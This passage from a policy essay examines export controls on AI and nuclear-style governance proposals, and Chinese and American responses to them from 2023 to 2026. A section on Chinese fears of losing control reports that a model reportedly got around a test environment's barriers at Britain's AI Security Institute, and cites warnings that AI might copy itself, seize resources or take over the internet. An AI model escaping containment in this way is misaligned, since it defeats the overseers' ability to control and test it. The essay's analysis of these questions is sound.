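The misuse argument fits the ban on malicious code well, but it fits solar power badly. One entry would require a licence for polysilicon technology if a single production line can make at least 30,000 tonnes a year, a measure of industrial scale with no obvious connection to danger. The ministry answers that solar technology has growing uses in spaceflight and defence. It has also promised to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced, according to its full statement on the financial news site JRJ (2026). Since a dangerous technology remains dangerous after a better one appears, this promise, like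 the top-ten test for AI models, suggests that the ministry also wants to protect a lead. Chinese analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) made the same point, explaining that China now exports technology as well as importing it and needs to stop core technologies from flowing out.

Foreign critics put more weight on bargaining power. "This is more than routine maintenance," the consultant Ryan Etzcorn said in The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), pointing out that the list covers industries where China holds a growing edge. An analyst quoted in KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* read the proposals as a response to Western restrictions. In its statement, the ministry mentions neither CoCom nor ZTE. It says only that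 the major economies all have such controls and that China has consulted international practice, so the influence of those earlier episodes on the proposals is an inference.

China's treatment of developing countries is stronger evidence against its claim of non-discrimination. In the same week as the AI proposals, China put new controls on tunnel boring machines, which cities need for underground railways. Chinese companies have about two-thirds of the market outside China, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules* (2026). China had already slowed shipments of these machines to India after border clashes in 2020 and 2021, because it suspected India of using them to dig tunnels near the disputed frontier. That is a real military concern, like the one American officials had about machine tools for CATIC, but India could fairly call the slowdown an undue restriction on a developing country.

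China has also promised to ease technology exports for joint work among members of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, which it launched with nearly 30 countries in July 2026. Favouring members of a group that China leads resembles the advantages it has long criticised in supplier regimes, although it would be easier to defend if any country could join.

Foreign export controls still prevent China from buying the best AI chips or the machines that make them. But since 2020 China has also decided which foreign buyers may have its own metals and machines. A company in India or Germany that depends on them can now be cut off by a foreign government, as ZTE was in 2018.

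## Nuclear-style proposals for AI and the Chinese replies, 2023–2025

Proposals to govern AI like nuclear technology had been circulating for more than three years when China drafted its own AI export controls in October 2026. The proposals differed considerably in whom they would restrict, so a Chinese objection to one does not always apply to the others.

### An IAEA for AI

In *Governance of superintelligence* (22 May 2023), OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, meaning future AI far beyond human ability. This international authority would oversee any project above a certain threshold of capability or computing power, though the three did not say where the threshold should be. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards and restrict how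 widely they released a model. Companies and open-source projects below the threshold would need no licence or audit.

They also suggested limiting how fast frontier capability could grow each year. Such a limit would let other developers catch up if it applied only to the most advanced one, but would preserve the existing ranking if it held every developer to the same yearly percentage.

The IAEA mainly inspects countries without nuclear weapons, whereas OpenAI's version would inspect the most advanced developers. That does not fit well with the claim that the proposal would entrench the leaders. But newcomers that reached the threshold would also face audits that the leaders had not faced when they built their first products.

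The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, took up the idea that July, at the Security Council's first debate on AI. Guterres (2023), in *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, welcomed calls from some member states for a new UN body and named three possible models: the IAEA, the organisation that sets standards for civil aviation and the panel that assesses climate science. The aviation and climate bodies do not exist to keep a technology from anyone. He also said that AI tools, unlike nuclear material, can move around the world "leaving very little trace", which would make an inspector's work difficult.

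### A club with China inside

Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, worked out a version based on non-proliferation, which they call NPT+. Only a few states would develop the most powerful AI, and they would agree on rules or norms for using it. They would compensate the countries they excluded, for example by giving them online access to models kept on the member states' computers.

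China would be one of the members. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a limited competition among major powers, and one advantage they see is that nobody would have to impose strict limits on Chinese or American computing infrastructure. A country such as Brazil or Indonesia would have much more reason to object than China.

The three authors concede that NPT+ "would entrench the divide between great and small powers". They also explain why a leader might like it. A state unsure whether it will win a race has reason to want limits on everyone, but once it is confident of winning, it may prefer rules about who can join. The authors think it is too early to choose between NPT+ and the alternatives, which include intrusive monitoring of every country and a single international monopoly.

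The same article treats American chip controls, which exclude China, as unilateral non-proliferation. A Chinese reader would therefore find that China belongs to the club in theory but is one of its targets in practice. The article also suggests that GPS trackers on chips, or a register of every advanced chip, could make the regime easier to enforce. The meters on CATIC's machine tools served a similar purpose.

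Whether NPT+ could work depends partly on whether countries can benefit from AI without owning the means to make it. Emery-Xu and colleagues think a regime that restricts the chips used for advanced AI would be difficult or impossible to build if ordinary industry needs the same chips.

### How to count a training run

Regulators can apply a compute threshold before anyone knows what a model can do. The European Union and the United States have both used such thresholds to impose duties on developers without banning any training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required American developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked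 the order in January 2025.

The usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token has a simple basis. For each token, every active parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many operations again. Meta and DeepSeek, an American and a Chinese developer, have both published the numbers needed:

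| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, July 2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |

Llama exceeds the European threshold but not the American one. DeepSeek-V3 falls below both because it uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token.

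If a developer keeps these numbers secret, a regulator can estimate the computation from the hardware instead. DeepSeek reported about 2.66 million chip-hours for the main part of the training, which is 9.6 billion chip-seconds. The Nvidia chips it used can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and large training runs often achieve about a third of that. At that rate, the total is 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations, very close to the other estimate. A regulator who assumed half the maximum speed would get 4.8 × 10²⁴, so the method can settle only clear cases.

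In these two cases the European threshold covers the American company but not the Chinese one, which had less computing power and used it sparingly. This could change as chips get cheaper, because a fixed threshold will cover a growing number of ordinary models, much as the MTOPS limits of the 1990s came to cover desktop computers. By then the leading companies will have lawyers and testing teams, which the companies trailing them may lack.

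### The diffusion rule of January 2025

A week before Biden left office, the US Commerce Department published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a rule that sorted countries into three tiers for buying advanced AI chips. The United States and 18 close allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, could buy almost without limit. China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and the other countries under American arms embargoes could buy practically none. All other countries, including India, Brazil, Poland and Switzerland, were in the middle tier. The standard allowance for a middle-tier country was roughly 50,000 top-end chips up to 2027, though approved data-centre operators could get more.

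The rule also restricted exports of the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, unless the developer had published them. Companies were to comply with most of the rule from 15 May 2025, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind it, complaining that it burdened American companies and reduced dozens of countries to second-tier status. The older controls on chip exports to China remained in force.

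This rule fits the entrenchment claim much better than an IAEA for AI does. One government wrote it, sorted buyers by country and set no limit on itself. It rationed chips even to NATO members that had not been accused of any wrongdoing. It failed before most of it took effect, partly because Nvidia and other American sellers, much like CoCom's members in 1956, did not want to lose customers.

### The suspicion, step by step

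Chinese suspicion of such proposals is best understood as a chain of four claims, each with a precedent in the disputes since 1949. This chain is a reconstruction, and neither the scholars nor the state media discussed below set it out in full.

| Claim | Precedent | Counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Those who are ahead write the rule | The NPT, which other governments finished before Beijing had a seat at the UN | The diffusion rule |
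| The line falls where they already stand | The 1963 test ban, which left underground tests free | NPT+, with membership for a few major powers |
| The access they promise does not follow | Help with nuclear energy, which developing countries said in 1995 they had not received | Online access to models that stay on members' computers |
| They make accusations on evidence that others cannot check | The *Yinhe* affair of 1993 | A charge that a country is hiding a large training run |

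Who writes the rules on AI depends on the forum. The United States wrote the diffusion rule alone, but China would have a vote on a UN agency and could veto any Security Council resolution that gave the agency powers.

The claim about where the line falls is weaker than it looks, because the NPT's line favoured China, and NPT+'s probably would too. Compute thresholds also restrict those above them, whereas the NPT exempted countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before its cut-off date.

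Promises of access are a more serious problem because a country that has only online access to a foreign model can lose it suddenly, as ZTE lost its supply of American parts. Chinese companies can also promise other countries access and then cut it off.

Evidence is the hardest problem to solve, whoever makes the accusation. China and the United States could settle the *Yinhe* dispute because inspectors could open the ship's containers. A copied model leaves no physical cargo to inspect, and Emery-Xu and colleagues add that states resist showing inspectors their cyber weapons, which lose most of their value once others know about them. Data centres might be easier to inspect because they are large and use a lot of electricity.

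Even if all four claims were true of some proposal, it might still make the world safer, because the claims are about who would bear the burden of making it safer.

### Su and Jia's two fallacies

Su and Jia answered the nuclear proposals at length in 2025, and very little of their argument is about fairness. They were replying to Guterres, to Kissinger and the Harvard scholar Graham Allison, and to the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who wanted to limit the spread of frontier AI as governments limit nuclear technology. (They say that Guterres borrowed the idea from Kissinger and Allison, but the article they cite came out in October 2023, three months after his speech.)

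People who compare AI with nuclear technology usually treat both as "leading" technologies, which give power to whichever country masters them first. Su and Jia reply, following the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, that it matters at least as much how widely a technology spreads through an economy. Electricity took about fifty years to raise productivity. They summarise the differences between the two technologies in a table, which in English reads roughly as follows:

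| | Nuclear technology | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Production | Concentrated, with a limited range of uses | Relies on open source and loose self-organisation, and spreads more easily |
| Risk | Clear, marked by "information asymmetry" | Dispersed and uncertain, marked by "common ignorance" |
| Control | Requires a centralised authority | A "regime complex" of overlapping rules that differ between countries |

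Information asymmetry, in this argument, means that a nuclear regulator knows what the danger is but not who has it. With AI, neither the regulator nor the developer can predict what will go wrong or where. Inspectors looking for known materials would therefore miss much of the risk.

The article describes a "disruptive-technology fallacy", the assumption that two technologies must be alike because both seem revolutionary. It argues that this fallacy does practical harm by turning AI into a matter of national security, which favours secret research over open source, and by drawing money and attention away from whatever the next important technology turns out to be. The article recommends regulating the components that allow AI to spread and leaving finished products alone. This is in some tension with its later doubts that export controls can contain AI, since chips are the most obvious such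 component.

The Cold War fallacy is to treat China and the United States as the two superpowers of the 1960s. The United States and the Soviet Union hardly traded with each other, while China and the United States depend on each other's supply chains, and many other governments and companies now influence the outcome. Su and Jia also point out that the superpowers cooperated partly because of frightening events such as the Cuban missile crisis, which have had no equivalent in AI. They suspect that some people use the comparison deliberately, and say that American hawks promote it to win support at home for a tougher line on China.

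Their main example is the diffusion rule, which they describe as an attempt to build a "technology blockade circle" around Washington's main competitors. They mention the complete ban for China, Russia and North Korea but not the rule's middle tier of countries, which would have supported their point about other countries. They expect the rule to backfire because past blockades led the target to replace imports with its own products, and they cite DeepSeek. They grant that DeepSeek's success may not mean China has broken through the American controls, but argue that a blockade is useless against a model that anyone can download. This argument is persuasive for finished models, but it does not show that a country without advanced chips can train the next one, and DeepSeek-V3 itself was trained on American chips.

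They compare AI to the internet, electricity and food safety, among other things, rather than to nuclear weapons. They even compare it to aspartame and polyethylene, which are useful mainly as ingredients in other products. They hope these comparisons will frighten the public less.

Western critics had already made most of the technical case against the nuclear model. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, pointed out that inspectors can detect tiny traces of plutonium and enriched uranium, whereas AI is essentially software. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), an American commentary, calls chips AI's closest equivalent to uranium but a poor one, because chips are smuggled and better algorithms reduce the need for them. Analysts can evidently reach Su and Jia's conclusion without remembering CoCom.

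Emery-Xu and colleagues disagree with Su and Jia about chips. They think AI's physical infrastructure may be easier to control than that of earlier technologies such as nuclear weapons, because the most advanced chips depend on ASML's machines. If the most dangerous models keep needing enormous numbers of those chips, the comparison with uranium is stronger than Su and Jia allow.

### Which texts name a precedent

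Su and Jia warn in one sentence that the nuclear comparison may remind countries of how the NPT restricted nuclear tests by late developers, and so tempt them to rush ahead while AI rules are still loose. A named precedent is the strongest grade of evidence, but this one is a passing remark and slightly inaccurate, since separate treaties deal with tests. Su and Jia are predicting how other countries will react, and do not claim that the treaty wronged China. They also mention past blockades but do not name any, so it is an inference that they had CoCom in mind.

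State media tend to use the vocabulary of the older disputes without naming them. *China's blueprint for global AI governance*, a December 2025 commentary that the People's Daily website republished from Guangming Online, complains of "exclusive blocs", "tech hegemony" and "digital colonialism". It also makes the entrenchment claim, accusing some countries of denying developing nations the right to climb the technological ladder. It appeals to history to show that blockades rarely succeed, but its example is a pair of DeepSeek models released that same month.

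Premier Li Qiang's warning in July 2025 that a few countries or companies might monopolise AI belongs in the same group. It recalls the phrase "nuclear monopoly" in China's 1964 statement. But "monopoly" is also the ordinary word for a market with one seller, such as the market for the best chip-making machines.

Similar wording is weak evidence of where an idea came from. The American writers in AI Frontiers call the nuclear regime "essentially an export cartel", which is harsher than anything in Su and Jia and does not draw on Chinese memory. This group of texts is also too small to show how often Chinese writers cite CoCom or the NPT when they discuss AI.

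### What Beijing proposed instead

Xi Jinping introduced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before Britain's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The Initiative states that all countries have an equal right to develop AI, whatever their size or political system. It opposes exclusive groups and technological monopolies that hold others back, and supports discussion of an international AI body within the UN. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan 2024) traces the Initiative's call to "ensure that AI always remains under human control" to a Chinese ministry's 2021 ethical guidelines.

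China then signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which governments acknowledged that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm but took on no new duties. Sheehan notes that Chinese officials had repeatedly worried about being excluded from international governance, so signing was also a way to stay involved. One would expect this worry from a government that had watched others write the NPT and the missile regime's rules, but Sheehan does not report any official making the connection.

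In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity. It passed by consensus, unlike the peaceful-uses resolutions.

A year later, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, Li proposed a world AI cooperation organisation. In a China Daily article, *Why China's AI initiative is critically important*, the American academic Simon (2025) reports that the proposal came with a 13-point plan covering open-source cooperation, infrastructure and access for poorer countries. Simon expects the organisation to set technical and safety standards, and thinks American companies might have to follow them if other markets made compliance a condition of sale.

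The proposal answers the complaints about who writes the rules and who gets access, but it offers much less on evidence. Simon mentions safety mechanisms and a dialogue on technology, and People's Daily mentions training and infrastructure, but neither mentions inspectors. OpenAI's proposal, by contrast, set out detailed inspection powers but offered only a general hope that people around the world would decide democratically on limits for AI.

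### Chinese experts who want limits

Some of China's most respected scientists think AI could be as dangerous as supporters of the nuclear-style proposals say. In 2021 Gao Wen, a laboratory director who had briefed the Politburo on AI, co-wrote a paper on systems that improve themselves until they far surpass human ability. He and his co-authors concluded that without enough countermeasures the result would "inevitably be catastrophic", according to Sheehan.

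Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, has gone further in public. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) quotes his 2024 speech in Shanghai, in which he compared AI to a new and far more powerful species and said that without action humanity would be "eliminated". In October 2023, he and Xue Lan, an adviser to the Chinese government, joined Bengio in calling on large technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

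Several Chinese experts have used nuclear comparisons themselves. In May 2023 Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and other Chinese academics signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In March 2024 Yao and other Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing and recommended red lines that AI developers should not cross. In their statement, they recalled how scientists and governments had worked together during the Cold War to avert nuclear catastrophe. Zhang Peng, head of the Chinese AI company Zhipu, also signed, although the limits would apply to his own products.

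A scientist can consistently sign such statements and reject NPT+, because comparing the dangers of AI and nuclear weapons does not require supporting a club of privileged states. Su and Jia reject the comparison too, and advise against centring public discussion on superintelligence or doomsday scenarios. In July 2024, Gao himself called human-level AI a distant possibility at the same conference where Yao demanded urgent work on safety.

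The concerned scientists gained an organisation in February 2025, when the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of existing institutes, debuted in Paris. Its members presented it as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, but as of June it did not test models itself and mainly represented China abroad. Singer and colleagues think that its founders are genuinely worried about catastrophe and that the government probably backed them mostly so it could take part in the international talks.

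## Restricted models and calls for a slowdown, 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models that the American company Anthropic had released three days earlier. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days. The order cut off access to finished models that people abroad were already using online, whereas the 2025 diffusion rule had dealt with chips and unpublished weights.

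### The comparison with enriched uranium

The following Monday, the Chinese technology site TMTPost published a contributed article by a commentator who writes as Jinduan, *最先进的大模型，开始像浓缩铀一样被出口管制* ("The most advanced models are coming under export controls like enriched uranium"). Uranium ore is common and governments leave it alone, Jinduan (2026) argues, but they watch uranium more closely than any other substance once it is enriched beyond a certain grade. In the article's analogy, the skills inside an AI model are also common, scattered through open-source code, technical forums and academic papers, and a developer enriches them by packing them into one system that answers a single prompt. Jinduan reasons that because weights can be copied without passing through customs, Washington could only cut off the supply at its source.

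Jinduan's precedent for AI controls is the control of nuclear technology. He writes that the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put nuclear materials and knowledge under government control, drove out private capital and cut scientists off from colleagues abroad. He adds that controls on enriched uranium then led to the IAEA, the NPT and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and he expects AI controls to become permanent and multilateral in the same way. He predicts that within ten years officially authorised reviewers will measure a model's "enrichment" before release, and that any model above a set level will automatically need an export licence.

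A named precedent is the strongest of the three grades of evidence, ahead of shared vocabulary and similar arguments, but Jinduan takes his from American history. He does not mention CoCom, ZTE or China's years outside the NPT, and his examples of exposed users are a developer in Singapore and a company in Berlin. He also dates all three nuclear bodies to the 1950s, but only the IAEA is that old. The NPT dates from 1968, and the nuclear suppliers first met in 1975. If AI followed the real timetable, the multilateral stage would take about thirty years from the first national law, so the precedent does not support a forecast for the next ten years.

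The 1946 act is still a better parallel than the NPT. It was one government's law and shut out allies too, ending American nuclear cooperation with Britain. The June order likewise covered every foreigner.

Jinduan expects the order to help the leaders' competitors, and he does not claim that it protects the leaders. He argues that customers will want models that nobody can switch off, so open models that run on a company's own computers will gain an advantage in reliability even if they are less capable. He gives the example of a firm that spends three months building its tools around Fable 5, loses access, and can recover no more than its last month's subscription. No firm could have done this, because the model was only three days old, but the same kind of dependence stopped ZTE in 2018. He writes for a commercial site and has no authority to speak for the state.

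### Nuclear weapons or nuclear energy

*Global Times* took up the nuclear comparison in a 23 July editorial, *“核能”还是“核武”？* (2026) ("'Nuclear energy' or 'nuclear weapons'?"). An opinion piece in the *New York Times* had suggested that Americans treat frontier AI as a nuclear weapon to be closely guarded, while the Chinese treat it as nuclear energy, a manageable technology that everyone should share. The editorial adopted this metaphor, calling it interesting, though perhaps not precise.

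The editorial argues that describing AI as a weapon is dangerous because it makes security depend on monopoly and turns any progress by a rival into a loss. That logic once kept a balance of terror, it says, but AI spreads much faster than nuclear technology, and copying or retraining a model costs almost nothing. People managed the risks of nuclear energy with international standards, shared technology and safety supervision instead of giving it up, and the editorial recommends the same for AI in place of an "iron curtain".

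*Global Times* overestimates how well the comparison supports its case. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, to which China belongs, controls civilian nuclear trade, so applying the "nuclear energy" model to AI would mean export licences and inspections. Su and Jia had warned against simple comparisons between AI and nuclear technology.

The editorial accuses Washington of trying to contain anyone who catches up, but it also says that American barriers have failed to hold China back and have left the United States afraid of being both overtaken and isolated. These claims are compatible because the editorial accuses Washington only of trying to entrench its lead, not of succeeding.

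The text includes "monopoly", "iron curtain" and Cold War thinking, but no treaty, embargo or supplier regime, so it belongs in the middle grade. Its central image comes from an American journalist, which makes the text poor evidence of what Chinese writers remember.

### Did Liao Fan call for nuclear-style controls?

A September headline attributed almost the opposite position to a Chinese scholar. ChinaTechNews' *Treat AI Like Nukes* (2026) reported that Liao Fan, who heads the world economics and politics institute of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, had suggested exploring mechanisms "inspired by international nuclear non-proliferation regimes" to monitor AI misuse and share information about it.

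In *向上向善，携手推进全球人工智能治理* (2026) ("For progress and for good, advancing global AI governance together"), published in *Guangming Daily* on 9 September, Liao argues that a few developed countries have used their head start to wall off algorithms, computing power and data. He says they export the technology, control the standards and keep the profits, so the strong get stronger and the weak get weaker. He accuses "certain countries" of a Cold War mentality and of building exclusive camps in chips and models behind a "small yard, high fence", the phrase American officials used for their own narrow but strict controls.

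All this is the entrenchment claim in familiar terms. Liao's account of the world's problems with AI does not mention nuclear weapons, the NPT or any other arms control treaty. The nuclear comparison therefore rests on ChinaTechNews's paraphrase of his proposals, which does not quote him, and it should count as unconfirmed. Even the paraphrase does not support the headline, because sharing information about misuse is very different from treating AI "like nukes".

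If the paraphrase is accurate, the comparison is favorable. Liao worries that terrorists and criminal gangs will use open-source models and commercial services to attack networks or make dangerous goods. China has supported nonproliferation against such groups for decades, so it would be natural for a Chinese scholar to borrow from that policy. His concern is in some tension with official enthusiasm for open-source models, which he lists among the easiest sources for criminals.

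### What Amodei proposed for China

On 12 September, three days after Liao's article, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei published an essay calling for a worldwide slowdown in AI development. He predicted that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months unless researchers agreed to slow down, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

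Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the United States and the world. He wanted Washington to keep restricting sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them, in order to preserve the American lead. But he wrote that pacing AI globally "will require cooperation with China".

Chinese replies came within days, along with answers to another American charge. The FBI and two other US agencies had just accused Chinese developers of "distilling" American models, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one.

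| Reply | What it answered | Charge |
|---|---|---|
| *Global Times* editorial, 13 September | Amodei's essay | A "Cold War playbook" for containing China |
| *China Daily* editorial, 14 September | Calls for moderation by Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk | A "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance |
| Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun, 14 September | A question about the essay | Fearmongering and confrontation that disrupt AI governance |
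| *People's Daily*, 16 September | The distillation accusation | A double standard that hides a bid for monopoly |

Guo, who has the clearest authority to speak for the government, gave the vaguest answer. He called for "open and inclusive" development and did not mention monopoly.

### Containment, the club and monopoly

The charge of containment is largely accurate for chips, since Amodei stated that the aim was to stay ahead of China. *Global Times* went further and claimed, in a passage quoted in CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, that the true purpose was to shut China out of global AI governance through "regulatory monopolies". That claim does not fit an essay that calls Chinese cooperation necessary. CoCom is the obvious candidate for the "Cold War playbook", but the passages that CNA and KPBS quote do not mention it, so the link remains an inference.

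A *China Daily* editorial questioned who writes the rules. It compared the three American companies to a club "whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced", and added that a global safety framework without China would not be global. China made the same complaint about the NPT and the missile regime. Only the argument is similar, however. The passages CNA quotes mention neither the NPT nor the missile regime, and anyone left out might make the same point.

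An agreement among companies to slow themselves down also differs from CoCom, which restricted outsiders. If Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI agreed to slow down and no Chinese company joined, Chinese developers would gain ground. The agreement could preserve American dominance only if combined with something that also held China back, such as the chip controls. *China Daily* therefore had a stronger case against Amodei's package than against a slowdown itself.

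As AsiaOne's *AI is not a 'monopoly of great powers', China's top newspaper says* (2026) reports it, the *People's Daily* commentary was about distillation, though its warning that AI is "not a monopoly of great powers" is easy to mistake for another answer to Amodei. Zhong Sheng, the paper's pen name for foreign affairs, argued that Americans call distillation standard when their own companies do it to Chinese models and an attack when the Chinese do it. The Commerce Ministry likewise accused Washington of pursuing a monopoly.

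Zhong Sheng also asked for a "non-discriminatory" environment for development. The Foreign Ministry uses the same word to describe the nonproliferation regime it wants. Chinese diplomats have used the word for so long that its appearance in *People's Daily* is weak evidence of what the writers had in mind.

If the United States wants China to cooperate on frontier safety while denying it frontier computing power, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked in comments to KPBS, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" American officials faced a similar problem in the 1990s and let Chinese rockets launch American satellites in return for promises on missiles. The parts of Amodei's essay that reached the Chinese press contained no comparable offer, though avoiding the danger may be inducement enough.

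### Chinese fears of losing control

Chinese officials have written several rules against losing control of AI, according to CNA, and would have had little reason to do so if they thought the danger was only an American pretext. A safety framework issued in September 2024 under China's cyberspace regulator stated that future AI might obtain resources on its own, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The regulator's 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. In May 2026 three government bodies told developers of AI agents to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. China has also begun drafting a compulsory national standard for agent safety.

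The threat comes from Chinese models as well as American ones. In August, researchers said that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had got around the barriers of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute.

On 13 September, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, accused "certain nations" of using their advantage in AI to obstruct other countries' innovation. He also warned that American models such as Mythos could find weaknesses in China's critical infrastructure. The threat he described gives Beijing an interest in limits on such models as well as a reason to catch up.

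The most striking example is in *Qiushi*, the party's theory journal. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026) ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance") appeared there under the byline Qing Yuan on 16 November, a month after China proposed export licences for its own best models. Qing Yuan condemns unilateral export controls and "club-style" circles that bypass the UN. He also writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraint, and that an intelligence explosion might threaten human survival. These warnings are close to Amodei's argument, and *Qiushi* has far more political weight than *Global Times*.

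Qing Yuan cites World Bank figures according to which a few developed countries have 87 per cent of large AI models and 91 per cent of venture capital in the industry. He explains the gap between rich and poor countries first by saying that many developing countries have weak digital infrastructure and lack the computing power and local-language data to train models. He then says that export controls have widened the gap.

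Xue Lan, a Tsinghua scholar and government adviser who signed a safety appeal with Yoshua Bengio in 2023, did use a historical comparison. In *推动全球人工智能治理制度构建* (2026) ("Building institutions for global AI governance"), published in *Guangming Daily* on 15 October, he wrote that developing countries fear a new "great divergence". Historians use that term for the period when industrialising Western countries pulled far ahead of China and the rest of the world. His precedent for entrenchment was therefore the Industrial Revolution, in which the leading countries needed no treaty or embargo to pull ahead.

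Xue criticised American export controls and "exclusive technology alliances", but he also recommended that the major powers handle the most sensitive questions in bilateral talks or small groups and leave technical standards to wider bodies. Such small groups would also be exclusive, though they would include China. *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, an October column in Singapore's *Straits Times* (Lim, 2026), similarly describes Beijing as wanting an equal seat where governments set AI standards.

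### The government talks

China and the United States were preparing such talks while their newspapers and officials traded accusations. Trump and Xi had agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a government dialogue on AI. Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security centre at Tsinghua, pointed out in *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* (2026) ("China and the United States should work together on AI safety") that the two governments had held no official talks on AI since May 2024. She argued that dialogue could help them manage common risks, build confidence on technical questions and keep rivalry from turning into a crisis, though she did not expect it to end their competition.

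Experts from the two countries had kept talking in the meantime. According to her centre's June 2026 report, *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* ("AI development, applications and governance in China and the United States"), the centre has held 14 rounds of talks with the Brookings Institution in Washington since October 2019. Each side has also published three reports explaining to the other what it means by AI terms. Agreed definitions might have helped in the dispute over the M-11 missile, when the two governments disagreed for years about what "range" meant.

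Xue dates the first round of the new government dialogue to mid-September, around the time of the angriest editorials. Trump then received Xi in Washington, and on 25 September the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune.

The talks show that Beijing was willing to talk despite its suspicion, and even Zhong Sheng had offered "constructive and professional" discussions in the commentary. But the talks are much weaker evidence that China would accept limits on its models, because taking part doesn't commit it to anything. For example, China held five rounds of dialogue with Wassenaar, and the membership stayed the same.

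### The American mirror image

Many Americans suspect that a slowdown would help China. On 14 September, Trump called efforts to make his administration slow AI development part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, KPBS reported. His reaction counts against *China Daily*'s account of a coordinated American strategy, since the president rejected a slowdown. Still, he and Amodei both wanted the United States to stay ahead, but disagreed about how to do it.

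The same pause could worry both Washington and Beijing. Suppose Chinese developers are eight months behind and American ones stop for six months. If the Chinese keep working at their usual pace, the gap shrinks to two months, which is what Trump fears. If they stop too, it stays at eight. If American companies spend the pause installing chips that China cannot buy, the gap could be wider when work resumes, which is the case *Global Times* has in mind.

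Another part of the American fear is that China would sign an agreement and cheat. The distillation charge adds to this fear, as does the White House's accusation that China stole from American AI laboratories on an industrial scale. China denies wrongdoing. Americans looking for a precedent could cite the missile components that kept reaching Pakistan after China's promises, or the accusation in February that China had secretly tested a nuclear device. Trump mentioned neither in the remarks KPBS quotes, so by the standard applied to Chinese writers, the influence of these precedents on him is also only an inference.

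Inspection would address both fears if it let each side confirm that the other had stopped, but it is also the issue on which they disagree most. Amodei's company wants independent monitors working inside AI developers. CNA notes that China has proposed nothing of the kind and relies instead on duties for developers, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing. A foreign government could not easily check any of these for itself.

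## What seven decades of controls did to leaders and latecomers

Trump and *Global Times* made opposite forecasts about who would gain from a pause in AI development. Nobody can test either forecast yet, but earlier controls lasted years or decades and left some evidence of who fell behind and who lost money. The table separates the intent of each control from any delay it caused.

| Control | Stated aim | Evidence of intent to keep a lead | Delay to China | Did China catch up? | Who paid |
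|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western embargo, 1949–94 | Limit communist military power | Strong for the early 1950s, when an American paper spoke of hampering China's industrialisation | Probably real, never measured | In part; its computers were about ten years behind in the 1970s | China; Western and Japanese exporters |
| Partial Test Ban, 1963 | End fallout, slow the arms race | Strong: Kennedy wanted to halt or delay the Chinese bomb | None visible | Yes, with a bomb in 1964 | Later testers that signed, such as India |
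| NPT, 1968 | Stop the spread of nuclear weapons | Two unequal classes of member | None | China was already in the upper class | States without the bomb |
| Missile regime, 1987 | Stop the spread of nuclear-capable missiles | Weak, apart from the exemption for aircraft | None shown | China already made such missiles | Chinese exporters and their customers |
| European arms embargo, 1989 | Respond to the Tiananmen killings | Little at first; strategic motives by 2015 | Several technologies withheld | Largely, with Russian help | China; European arms makers |
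| American computer limits, 1990s | Keep fast computers out of weapons work | Little | Short, because the limits rose with the market | Yes, in speed | Chinese buyers; American makers |
| Nuclear suppliers' rule, 1992 | Keep civilian exports out of bomb programmes | Members saw India and Pakistan as the main targets | None | Joined the group in 2004 | India until 2008; Pakistan |
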